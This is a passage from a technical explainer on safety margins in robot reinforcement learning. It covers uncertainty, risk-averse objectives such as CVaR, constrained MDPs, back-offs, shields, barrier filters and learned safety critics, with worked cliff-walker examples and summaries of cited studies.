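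### Caution that fades and caution that lasts

As a robot gathers experience in one place, its networks' predictions should converge, so $\operatorname{Var}[f]$ shrinks and the extra caution disappears. Transition noise affects the other term. If gusts make a manoeuvre end in a crash half the time, well-trained networks will all predict a crash probability of 50%. More data make that estimate more precise but do not lower it, so the robot should still slow down or choose another route.

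The same distinction applies to distance. Suppose that a walker doesn't know the prevailing wind. Before setting out, the walker's estimate of the steady drift per step has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, and gusts add independent errors of 10 centimetres. After $n$ observed steps, the standard deviation of the error in the drift estimate, in metres, is

$$\sigma_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.5^2+n/0.1^2}} .$$

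The table shows the back-off that limits the walker's chance of being over the edge to 0.1%, after the next step and at the end of a hundred steps without steering. In both cases the walker allows for the currently estimated drift.

| Steps observed | Back-off for the next step (m) | Back-off for a hundred steps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 155 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 4.4 |
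| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Drift known exactly | 0.31 | 3.1 |

The further ahead the walker plans, the longer the margin for uncertainty about the drift takes to disappear. After the walker has taken ten steps, this uncertainty adds only 5% to the back-off for the next step but more than triples the back-off for a hundred steps, because an error in the drift estimate repeats at every step.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can make a controller too bold or too cautious. A robot that treats gusts as uncertainty that learning can reduce will become bolder with experience, even though the danger stays the same. A policy trained with domain randomisation but without memory treats a fixed property of the robot as permanently unknown, so it is as cautious after a thousand flights as on its first.

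Networks can also agree and still be wrong, because networks that learn from similar data can share a mistake. Kahn and colleagues warn that overconfident estimates could lead to catastrophic failures, while overly pessimistic ones would keep the robot permanently slow. They suggest pessimism as one explanation for the real drone's poor final performance. Another is that their method did not actively look for better strategies, so the drone may have ended up with a poor one.

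Caution about the model should disappear only if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. A drone's battery weakens during a flight, so data from the first minute are slightly inaccurate by the time it lands. Ferede and colleagues flew each policy first with a full battery and last with a nearly empty one. The five-inch drone with 20% randomisation passed 48 gates on both its first and last flights.

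## Risk-averse objectives in reinforcement learning

Kahn and colleagues' robots slowed down more in unfamiliar places than a risk-neutral robot with the same predictions would have. Other designers add caution by making the objective itself risk-averse. Noise near a hazard already makes a risk-neutral agent keep a margin, and how much distance a risk-averse objective adds to that margin depends on the risk measure and the hazard.

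### Three ways to weigh bad outcomes

Let $C$ be the total cost of a walk, which varies from one walk to the next because of the gusts. Three measures are common:

- *Exponential utility* is $\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta C}]$. When $\theta$ is positive, costly walks dominate the average. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the measure approaches the expected cost.
- *Mean-variance* is $\mathbb{E}[C]+k\operatorname{Var}[C]$, where $k$ sets the penalty for variability.
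- *CVaR* is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of walks. It equals the expected cost when $\alpha$ is 1 and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that exponential utility is close to the mean plus $\theta/2$ times the variance when $\theta$ is small.

Suppose a path along the edge costs 20, with a 1% chance of a fall that adds 100. A path further inland costs 20 or 23 with equal probability, depending on the mud. The average costs are nearly equal, but the edge path has a much longer tail.

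| Measure | Edge path | Inland path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Mean-variance, $k=0.01$ | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Exponential utility, $\theta=0.02$ | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 22 | 23 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 30 | 23 |

A risk-neutral walker takes the edge path. Most of the risk-averse walkers go inland, but one who minimises CVaR over the worst half of walks prefers the edge even more strongly than the risk-neutral walker does. This is because every walk in the worst half of the inland path's outcomes is muddy, while only one in fifty in the edge path's worst half ends in a fall. CVaR favours the inland path only when $\alpha$, the fraction of worst walks it averages over, is below one third.

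Mean-variance has a different flaw in that it penalises good luck. With $k=0.1$, it ranks a walk that always costs 20 above one that has a 99% chance of costing 20 and a 1% chance of costing nothing. It is also hard to optimise. Prashanth and Fu cite a proof that finding the best mean-variance policy is NP-hard even when the model is known, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### How much distance risk aversion adds

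When the walker takes a single step near a sharp cliff, the cost of clearance is certain and only the fall is random. If a fall costs $K$ and has a probability $p$ below $\alpha$, it contributes $Kp/\alpha$ to CVaR. Minimising CVaR over the worst 1% is therefore the same as minimising expected cost with the fall penalty multiplied by 100. For rare falls, a mean-variance objective multiplies the penalty by about $1+kK$, and exponential utility multiplies it by $(e^{\theta K}-1)/\theta K$.

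The next table uses the earlier values of $K=1000$, a cost of 1 per metre of clearance, and gusts with a standard deviation of half a metre.

| Objective | Best clearance (m) | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.83 | 1 in 7,800 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 2.12 | 1 in 89,000 |
| Mean-variance, $k=0.01$ | 2.13 | 1 in 98,000 |
| Exponential utility, $\theta=0.005$ | 2.24 | 1 in 280,000 |
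| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.38 | 1 in 1 million |

Even under the strictest of these objectives, noise alone accounts for 1.83 of the 2.38 metres. The other 0.55 metres make a fall about 130 times less likely because the Gaussian's tail is so thin.

Risk aversion gives only a little protection against a wrong noise model. Suppose the planner assumes that gusts have a standard deviation of half a metre, but the real value is one metre. The risk-neutral optimum for the real gusts is 3.46 metres. Minimising CVaR over the worst 1% under the wrong assumption makes up only a third of the missing distance, and the walker falls on about one step in 114.

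CVaR can also reduce the margin when the hazard is mild. Suppose the drop is only a shallow stream, wet feet are as bad as three metres of clearance, and the gusts have a standard deviation of one metre. A risk-neutral walker keeps 60 centimetres from the water. A walker who minimises CVaR over the worst 1% keeps no distance at all. At any clearance below 2.33 metres, the worst 1% of steps all end in the stream, so a small clearance adds its own penalty without keeping any of those steps dry. A larger clearance keeps some of them dry, but the clearance and the remaining risk together are at least as bad as 3.39 metres of clearance, compared with 3 metres for walking at the water's edge, where all of the worst 1% end in the stream.

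### Exponential cost and stronger corrections

The linear–quadratic problem has an exact solution under exponential utility. In a simple example, a walker at distance $x$ from a line steers with velocity $u$, and gusts add variance $s^2$ to the walker's position per unit of time. The cost per unit of time is $\frac12x^2+\frac12u^2$. By certainty equivalence, the optimal policy for a risk-neutral walker is to return to the line at speed $x$, regardless of $s$.

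Over a short time $h$, a gust moves the walker by about $s\sqrt h$ and changes the cost-to-go by about $J's\sqrt h$ in one direction or the other. The variance of that change is $s^2h(J')^2$, and exponential utility adds $\theta/2$ times this amount. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation therefore gains a term:

$$-\frac{\partial J}{\partial t}=\min_u\left[\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12u^2+uJ'+\tfrac12s^2J''+\tfrac12\theta s^2(J')^2\right].$$

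The best action is still $u=-J'$. Over a long walk, $J$ is $\frac12gx^2$ plus an amount that does not depend on $x$, so $u=-gx$. Collecting the terms in $x^2$ gives $1-g^2+\theta s^2g^2=0$, and hence

$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\theta s^2}} .$$

| $\theta s^2$ | Gain $g$ | Standard deviation of the distance from the line | Expected cost, relative to the risk-neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.71s$ | 1 |
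| 0.5 | 1.41 | $0.59s$ | 1.06 |
| 0.75 | 2 | $0.50s$ | 1.25 |
| 1 | no finite value | – | – |

The gain depends on $\theta$ and the gust variance $s^2$ only through their product $\theta s^2$, so doubling a risk-averse walker's $\theta$ changes the gain just as doubling the variance does. Risk aversion therefore acts like amplified noise. In several dimensions the amplification is uneven. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021), which limits risk with a constraint instead of an exponential, finds that the corrections become stronger in directions that are both heavily penalized and noisy.

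When the product reaches 1, the penalty for variability cancels the whole benefit of steering, and the gain grows without bound as the walk gets longer. At a product of 2, the objective is infinite for every policy if the walk lasts longer than 1.57 units of time. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) gives the corresponding limit for discrete steps and credits the linear solution to a 1973 paper by Jacobson.

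Exploration noise need not have the same effect as wind. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, adds random errors to the controller's commands. The best gain does not change if the cost penalises the command the system receives, including the errors, because the cost is then symmetric about the best command and symmetric errors do not move it. The gain does change if the cost penalises only the intended command. In both cases, $\theta$ and the errors must be small enough for the objective to stay finite.

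### An opponent who pays for the gusts

The same rule solves a game with no probabilities in it. An opponent chooses each gust $w$ to maximize the controller's cost minus a penalty of $w^2/(2\theta s^2)$ per gust. Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* that exponential utility in a linear–quadratic problem has the same solutions as this game.

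In the walker's case, the opponent's best gust pushes the walker away from the line at speed $\theta s^2gx$. When $\theta s^2 = 0.75$, the opponent pushes outwards at $1.5x$ and the walker pushes back at $2x$. When $\theta s^2 = 1$, the opponent's penalty for a gust equals the walker's penalty for the same push, and the walker can no longer win.

The stronger gain therefore also protects against some errors in the model. If the ground slopes so that the walker slides away from the line at speed $ax$, the risk-neutral rule fails once $a$ exceeds 1, while a gain of 2 works up to $a=2$. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) describes this protection as an implicit limit on how strongly even the worst disturbance can affect the system.

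Risk aversion does not move the set point, the line that the controller steers the walker towards. If an engineer draws that line ten centimetres from a drop and a gust carries the walker safely inland, a risk-averse walker will return towards the drop faster than a risk-neutral one. The stronger gain produces extra clearance only if the line is already well away from the drop. With a product of 0.75, the back-off for a 0.1% risk at any one moment then falls from $2.2s$ to $1.5s$, so the walker can follow a line closer to the edge at the same risk.

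### No randomness, no extra margin

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, list the axioms that measures such as CVaR satisfy. These axioms imply that the risk of a deterministic cost $c$ is $c$ itself. The same holds for the other two measures, because exponential utility gives $\frac1\theta\ln e^{\theta c}=c$ and a deterministic cost has no variance.

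In a simulator without randomness, a deterministic policy has a single cost from each starting point, so every risk measure ranks policies as expected cost does. On the standard cliff grid, the 13-step route beside the edge has a lower CVaR than the 15-step route inland, however small $\alpha$ is. An agent trained there to minimise CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes can therefore still learn to walk along the edge.

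Without noise, the risk-neutral optimal policy remains optimal under CVaR and exponential utility even when the starting point is random, because it has the lowest cost from every start and raising costs never improves either measure. A mean-variance objective can change the policy, but not usefully, since it may reward an agent for wasting steps on easy starts to make its costs more uniform.

To get a margin from a risk-averse objective, the designer has to add randomness to training. Exploration noise or domain randomisation is enough, but the margin then fits that randomness and not the real wind. Errors in a network's estimate of the return distribution may also produce some unintended caution.

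### Counting the same uncertainty twice

It is a mistake to allow for the same uncertainty twice. Suppose an engineer, to be safe, both doubles the measured standard deviation of the gusts and minimises CVaR over the worst 1%. At the cliff edge, with true gusts of half a metre, doubling the noise alone raises the clearance from 1.83 to 3.46 metres, and using CVaR alone raises it to 2.38 metres. Doing both raises it to 4.60 metres. The result can be worse in the exponential problem. If $\theta s^2$ is 0.5, doubling the variance in the model raises it to 1, where no finite gain exists.

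Using both is reasonable if they represent different things, for example if the larger noise accounts for a sensor missing from the recordings. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat transition noise and model uncertainty separately. They take the expected return over the transition noise under each possible model, then apply a risk measure to the distribution of those expected returns across models.

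In the example of the two paths, suppose the chance of a fall on the edge path is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The expected cost of the edge path is then 20.2 or 21.8, against 21.5 inland, so a planner that judges by the worse model goes inland. If the walker learns that the chance is exactly 1%, the expected cost of the edge path is known to be 21.0, and the planner chooses it under any outer risk measure. Learning removes the caution caused by uncertainty about the chance of a fall, leaving only the risk-neutral response to the gusts.

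### One judgment or many

A designer can apply a risk measure once, to the total cost of the journey, or again at every step. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, call these *static* and *nested* risk. A nested measure $\rho$ replaces the average in dynamic programming:

$$J_t(x)=\min_u\,\rho\big(g_t+J_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\big).$$

*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill et al., 2024) describes nested measures as the more conservative choice. Suppose that a walker falls only if two gusts come in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of a fall is 1%, so static CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes counts a tenth of the penalty, while nested CVaR counts all of it. After one gust, the worst 10% of outcomes are all falls, so nested CVaR rates that position as badly as a fall. Before the first gust, the worst 10% of outcomes all lead to that position, so the planner acts as if the fall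 were certain.

The excess can grow with the length of the journey. If each of a hundred steps has an independent Gaussian delay with a standard deviation of one second, static CVaR over the worst 10% adds 18 seconds to the expected time, while nested CVaR adds 175 because it in effect treats every delay as a bad one.

However, nesting does not always compound caution. If a single gust is enough to cause a fall, the probability of such a gust is 0.1% at each of ten steps, and a fall carries a penalty of 100, then static CVaR over the worst 10% adds 10.0 and nested CVaR adds 9.6. Exponential utility gives the same result whether static or nested, which is why Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends it as a basis for dynamic programming. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution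 of the cost, such as CVaR, only the expectation and the worst case can be both static and nested.

Static CVaR is easier to interpret, but its best policy depends on the past. An equivalent definition shows why:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\tau\left\{\tau+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\tau,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Once the threshold $\tau$ is fixed, the walker minimises the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds it. Suppose that $\tau$ is 30 and the walker reaches a fork where the safe path costs 10 and the risky path costs 5 with a 90% chance and 25 otherwise. If the walker has spent 10, it should take the safe path, which keeps the total cost below the threshold, because the risky path would lead to an average excess of 0.5. If it has spent 25, it should take the risky path, which leads to an average excess of 2, compared with 5 for the safe path. A policy that minimises static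 CVaR may therefore pass closer to a hazard after a run of bad luck than it otherwise would.

The agent therefore has to keep track of how much of the threshold is left. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) add this remaining amount to the state, following a 2011 method by Bäuerle and Ott. The older method gave the agent a learning signal only at the end of an episode, whereas Muni and colleagues spread the signal over the steps. They also report that Chow and colleagues' well-known method of splitting CVaR across steps does not recover the best policy.

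### CVaR in simulated navigation

Muni and colleagues tested their method on a grid where a robot has to reach a goal without driving into craters. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and each crater a penalty of 10, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They changed only $\alpha$, from 1 down to 0.01, so any change of route comes from risk aversion. A single training run covers every value of $\alpha$. They repeated the run with ten random seeds and simulated 10,000 journeys for each policy.

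The risk-neutral robot took a corridor along the bottom of the map. Between $\alpha=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the policy switched to a longer, safer route. Crater entries fell as risk aversion increased. Muni and colleagues measured crater entries and returns but not the distance from the craters, so the experiment does not show how much clearance the longer route added.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also measured distance and time. It simulated a robot crossing a 12-metre square among 20 moving obstacles, which do not make way and may suddenly veer left or right. The robot's commands had to satisfy a barrier condition for the three nearest obstacles, with CVaR in place of the average. For Gaussian noise, CVaR over the worst 10% requires a back-off of 1.75 standard deviations, the same as a chance constraint with a 4% limit, so the two constraints are equivalent in this case.

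A neural network chose the robot's command and, for each obstacle, a risk level and an extra distance to keep from it. This robot succeeded in 97.0% of 500 test runs. A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 58.2%, and a controller with the CVaR condition at a fixed risk level succeeded in 54.6%.

Yet the most successful robot had the smallest clearance of the three. Its closest approach to an obstacle averaged 0.70 metres, compared with 0.92 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.80 for the fixed-risk controller. These averages include only successful runs, and the weaker controllers probably succeeded mostly when the obstacles left plenty of room. It is also unclear how much longer the new method takes. In the main comparison, it took 6.9 seconds and ordinary reinforcement learning took 6.2, but in a second comparison, where its reported success rate was the same,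 it took 14.4 seconds.

The second comparison helps separate the effect of the risk level from that of the extra distance. With both fixed, the robot succeeded in 84.8% of runs. Adapting only the risk level raised this to 85.4%, and adapting only the distance raised it to 92.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning directly how much room to leave. The robot knew the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements, so the results don't show how it would cope with a wrong noise model.

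Strong risk aversion can do serious harm. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, which tested a simulated boat among obstacles and hidden currents. They used *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which a network estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. A designer can make a trained agent more cautious by having it compare actions by the CVaR of those distributions. The table gives the success rates of a standard distributional agent, trained with a risk-neutral objective, over 150 layouts at each difficulty.

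| Returns that the agent considers | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All (risk-neutral) | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Worst 75% | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Worst 50% | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Worst 25% | 30.7% | 17.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to ignoring most of the distribution, but there are other possible reasons. Muni and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step optimises neither static nor nested risk. An agent that expects a bad outcome from every action has little reason to prefer one over another. The most cautious boat also took 83 seconds on its successful easy runs, compared with 35 for the risk-neutral one, and used less energy. It may have moved so weakly that the currents had more time to carry it off course. Zhang and colleagues counted leaving the area as a collision and did not report clearance, so the boat may have kept further from the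 obstacles while failing more often.

Their own method varies the weights on different parts of the distribution during training, by amounts that shrink as training goes on. After training, the agent judges each action by the least favourable weights within a small distance of equal weighting. With this method, the boat succeeded in 86.7% of the hard layouts. The new agent succeeded in 82.7% even when it acted risk-neutrally, so most of the gain over the standard agent came from the training. The remaining four percentage points amount to six of the 150 layouts.

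The risk aversion in this last step was also very mild. If the predicted returns are Gaussian, it lowers an action's value by 0.1 standard deviations, whereas CVaR over the worst 25% lowers it by 1.27. Zhang and colleagues chose an even milder setting for a simulated indoor drone, equivalent to about 0.01 standard deviations. The drone succeeded in 84.3% of runs, compared with 84.0% when it acted risk-neutrally. The best standard agent for the drone used CVaR over the worst half of returns and succeeded in 70.2% of runs. It collided slightly less often than the new agent, in 6.2% of runs instead of 7.0%, but in most of its failures it apparently ran out of time.

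## Constraints, tightened limits and safety filters in reinforcement learning

A risk-averse objective makes an agent more cautious, but the designer finds out only afterwards how much this widens the safety margin. Many designers prefer to set a limit and have the agent maximize reward within it. The margin then depends on which quantity they limit and how closely the learning algorithm approaches that limit.

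### The constrained MDP and its multiplier

In a constrained MDP, the safety cost might be 1 for every step inside a hazard. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total safety cost, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le D ,$$

where $D$ is the safety budget. The Lagrangian method replaces the budget with a price $\lambda$, the *multiplier*, on each unit of safety cost:

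1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and safety cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the safety cost was over the budget. Lower it, but never below zero, if the cost was under.
4. Repeat until the policy and the price settle.

The walker takes a single step near the cliff, in gusts with a standard deviation of half a metre. The penalty is 1 for each metre of clearance and $\lambda$ for a fall, and the limit is one fall per thousand steps. At $\lambda=50$ the walker keeps 1.36 metres from the edge and falls 3.3 times per thousand steps, so $\lambda$ has to increase. At $\lambda=500$ the walker keeps 1.73 metres from the edge and falls 0.27 times per thousand steps, so $\lambda$ has to decrease. It settles at 148, with a clearance of 1.55 metres, which is the back-off for a 0.1% risk.

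The final price is also an exchange rate. Allowing 1.1 falls per thousand instead of 1 would save about 1.5 centimetres of clearance.

If the gusts double in strength, the multiplier settles at 297 and the risk of a fall stays at one in a thousand. If the multiplier were fixed at 148, the walker would fall about twice as often as the limit allows. But the multiplier adjusts only after the fall rate has gone above or below the limit, so the policy may swing between too risky and too cautious during training.

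### Spending the whole budget

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, then the best policy within the budget uses all of it.

To see why, suppose that the best allowed policy left some budget over. The agent could follow that policy most of the time and an unconstrained optimum occasionally. The expected reward and cost of the mixture are weighted averages of those of the two policies. A small enough share of the riskier policy would therefore raise the reward and still fit the budget, so the original policy was not the best one after all. (The formal proof mixes the frequencies with which the two policies visit states and take actions, because a single policy can always reproduce the mixed frequencies.)

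On the cliff grid, suppose a gust pushes the agent one cell towards the cliff after 0.2% of its moves. The agent then falls on about 2% of crossings if it takes the 13-step route along the edge, and on none if it takes the 15-step route inland. If it has to minimise steps while falling on at most 0.5% of crossings, the best policy is to take the edge route on one crossing in four and the inland route on the rest.

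An agent can use its whole safety budget and still keep some clearance, as the single-step walker does by aiming 1.55 metres inland every time. How much clearance it keeps depends on what the safety cost counts. If the cost counts steps inside a hazard, the agent will enter the hazard as often as the budget allows. A budget on the average cost also doesn't determine how harm is spread across journeys. An average of one unit per journey could mean one unit on every journey, or a hundred units on one journey in every hundred.

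Many learning algorithms settle at an expected safety cost below the allowed limit. Fan and colleagues designed theirs to reach the limit by splitting each policy update into two parts. One part raises the reward in directions that leave the expected safety cost unchanged. The other moves the cost towards the limit, lowering it if it is over and raising it if it is under. In a navigation task from the benchmark Safety-Gymnasium, their agent earned a higher reward than two older methods, CRPO and ESPO. It kept its cost near the limit, while the older methods settled well below it. Fan and colleagues tested only this task and warn that the result does not establish a general ranking.

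The second part has the drawback of raising the safety cost even where this gains no reward. In the paper's convergence proof, the cost always ends at the budget. If the best policy needs only half the budget, the method would still raise the cost to the full budget. An ordinary multiplier would fall to zero in that case and leave the policy unchanged.

Older methods left part of the risk budget unused, which created an unplanned safety margin that a better optimiser removes. Suppose careless training leaves the walker at half the permitted risk, with a clearance of 1.65 metres instead of 1.55. If the real gusts are 20% stronger than the simulated ones, this walker falls 3.1 times per thousand steps, while the perfectly trained one falls 5.0 times. Both rates are far over the budget of one fall per thousand steps, so the accidental margin gives little protection. It would also vary with the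 algorithm and the training run. A designer who wants a margin does better to tighten the limit deliberately.

### Back-offs found by simulation

With known Gaussian noise, the back-off is a fixed number of standard deviations. For a neural network that controls a nonlinear process, the size of the deviations depends on the policy, and the policy in turn depends on the back-off. In 2020, chemical engineers got round this by repeated simulation. The method of Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, works as follows:

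1. Train a policy without any back-off.
2. Simulate it many times with random parameters, and choose an initial back-off for each limit from the spread of the results.
3. Retrain the policy with the tightened limits, simulate again and count the runs that break a real limit.
4. Scale the back-offs up if there are too many such runs and down if there is room to spare, then return to step 3.

The method was tested on a simulated tank of cyanobacteria that produce phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate, and must keep the nitrate concentration under one limit and the ratio of product to biomass under another. At least 99% of batches had to respect both limits throughout, with 99% statistical confidence. The back-offs, which tighten the limits, lowered the final product concentration by 8%, from 0.172 to 0.159.

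Requiring statistical confidence that a policy stays within its limits adds a further safety margin. Petsagkourakis and colleagues simulated 500 batches for each check, and at that sample size a policy meets the requirement only if no batch breaks a limit. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.14% would fail the check half the time, although the requirement permits a rate of 1%.

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, applied back-offs to Q-learning. One network estimates the value of each action, and others predict the worst violation of each limit in the rest of the batch if the agent takes that action. The agent picks the most valuable action that is still predicted to meet every limit after the back-off is added to the predicted worst violation. The agent applies the back-off when it chooses an action,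 so engineers can adjust it after training. The table compares this method with a planner that assumes average parameters and no noise. The second process in the table is a chemical reactor with limits on temperature and volume.

| Process | Controller | Batches that break a limit | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorant | Q-learning, no back-off | 82% | 0.169 |
| Colorant | Q-learning with back-off | 1% | 0.166 |
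| Colorant | Noise-free planner | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor | Q-learning, no back-off | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor | Q-learning with back-off | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor | Noise-free planner | 66% | 714 |

As at the sharp cliff, the noise-free planner's path rests on the limit, and random deviations carry roughly half the batches over it.

The back-off reduced output by 2% in the colorant process and by 22% in the reactor, even though Pan and colleagues allowed violations in only 1% of colorant batches and 10% of reactor batches. Without the back-off, the colorant batches broke the nitrate limit often but only slightly, so a small adjustment was enough. A policy's violation rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much output it will lose by respecting the limit.

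All these figures come from simulations that drew their parameters from the same distributions as the simulations used to set the back-offs. A real tank whose bacteria vary more than in the simulations would violate the limits more often.

### Shields that switch to a backup policy

A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each action of a learned policy and replaces it if necessary. The designer does not have to retrain the policy or even understand it.

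The simplest filter is a *shield* that switches between the learned controller and a backup, which for a wheeled robot may just apply the brakes. Before each learned action, the shield predicts the next state and checks whether the backup could still bring the system safely to rest from there. It allows the action if so and otherwise switches to the backup.

When disturbances are random, one simulation of a backup manoeuvre is weak evidence that it is safe. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) therefore simulate the manoeuvre many times, draw a box around the simulated states at each future step, and require the whole box to be clear of the hazard. The margin is the size of the box, so it grows with the noise and shrinks if the backup controller steers well.

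The proof shows that a system that can recover now will very probably still be able to recover after the next step, but the guarantee does not extend over unlimited time.

Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulated runs to estimate the boxes. For a state with four variables, their formula guarantees with 99% confidence that a box contains at least 84% of the outcomes at its step. This bound is very loose, because a new run can be outside the box only if it is the most extreme of 1,501 in one of eight directions, which has a probability of at most 0.5%. But to save time, they computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere, which breaks the formal guarantee.

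In three simulated tasks, one with a pole on a cart and two with a particle among obstacles, the shielded system stayed safe in all 150 runs of each task. In the hardest task, it reached the goal about 20% less often than the learned policy alone. A shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than no shield, so nearly all the benefit came from the boxes. (A clean record over 150 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.)

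### Barrier conditions that correct each action

A barrier filter is less abrupt than switching. It changes the learned action by the smallest amount that satisfies a barrier condition, which limits how fast the system may approach the hazard.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) bases the condition on a backup policy. The filter predicts the backup manoeuvre from the present state and limits how fast an action may use up the room the manoeuvre has left. The margin therefore depends on the quality of the backup policy. A poor one needs a lot of room, so the filter has to intervene early. Yun and colleagues first train a backup policy to reach a small, certified safe region as quickly as possible, then train the task policy with the filter in place.

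They tested it on two tasks in which following the target path exactly would break a limit. A simulated vehicle follows a line that weaves 2.5 metres to either side, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. A simulated drone flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it may not cross. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 runs.

| Method | Vehicle, safe runs | Vehicle, sideways error (m) | Drone, safe runs | Drone, position error (m) |
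|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |
| Barrier filter, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Switching shield | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| Large fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |

Some of the vehicle's error is unavoidable, since even a vehicle that followed the line perfectly up to the 1.8-metre limit and then waited there would have an error of about 0.35 metres. The learned backup therefore removed most of the error that the hand-designed backup had added. The Lagrangian method followed the line equally well but left the permitted region in 70% of runs. The large fixed penalty kept the vehicle safe but with twice the error, which reflects the old difficulty of choosing a penalty without knowing how much risk will result.

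Yun and colleagues also removed the filter from the drone after training, and no run was safe. When they trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every run was safe but the tracking errors were 41–45% worse. A policy trained with a filter learns to rely on the filter for safety and keeps no margin of its own, which is efficient as long as the filter works.

The safety proof assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no noise. Suppose a task always draws a walker towards an edge, so that the filter is always active. In still air, the filter lets the distance $h$ to the edge shrink at a rate of $\alpha h$, and the walker never reaches it. If gusts add variance $v$ per second, the distance instead fluctuates around zero with standard deviation $\sqrt{v/(2\alpha)}$, and the walker spends half the time over the edge. For $v=0.04$ square metres per second and $\alpha=1$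 per second, the standard deviation is 14 centimetres. To limit the risk of being over the edge at any moment to 0.1%, the designer would have to set the filter's edge 44 centimetres inland of the real one. Wang and colleagues' CVaR condition, from the last section, is another way to account for noise.

### Learned safety critics

A barrier filter of this kind needs a model that predicts the backup manoeuvre. For a legged robot on rough ground, a good model may not exist, and a stumble may lead to a fall only several steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use past runs to train a group of neural networks, each called a *safety critic*, to predict whether the robot will get through the next $H$ time steps without a failure. The filter lets the critic's score decrease only gradually towards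 a threshold and corrects any action that would lower it faster.

Here the margin is the threshold, measured in predicted probability instead of metres. A score of 3, for example, means a predicted 95% chance of getting through the horizon. The physical room this gives the robot depends on what the networks have learned.

Disagreement between the networks affects the filter in two opposing ways. The filter relies on the more pessimistic networks, so disagreement makes it intervene sooner. But it also makes each correction smaller. If the score needs to rise by $\Delta$ and $a$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the action, the filter changes the action by

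$$\frac{\Delta}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s}\,a ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions and $\lambda_s$ a constant. When $\sigma^2/\lambda_s$ equals $\lVert a\rVert^2$, the robot gets half the correction that the critic calls for. This makes sense if an unsure critic may well push in the wrong direction, but it means that the corrections are weakest where the robot has the least experience.

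Ju and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes. A policy with ordinary domain randomisation and no filter failed often, even when action errors were rare. The robot with the safety critic succeeded most often across the tests, more often than one with a learned barrier that covered only the next step. These tests include the noise that Yun and colleagues leave out, but the critic's predictions are estimates, so they do not prove that the robot is safe.

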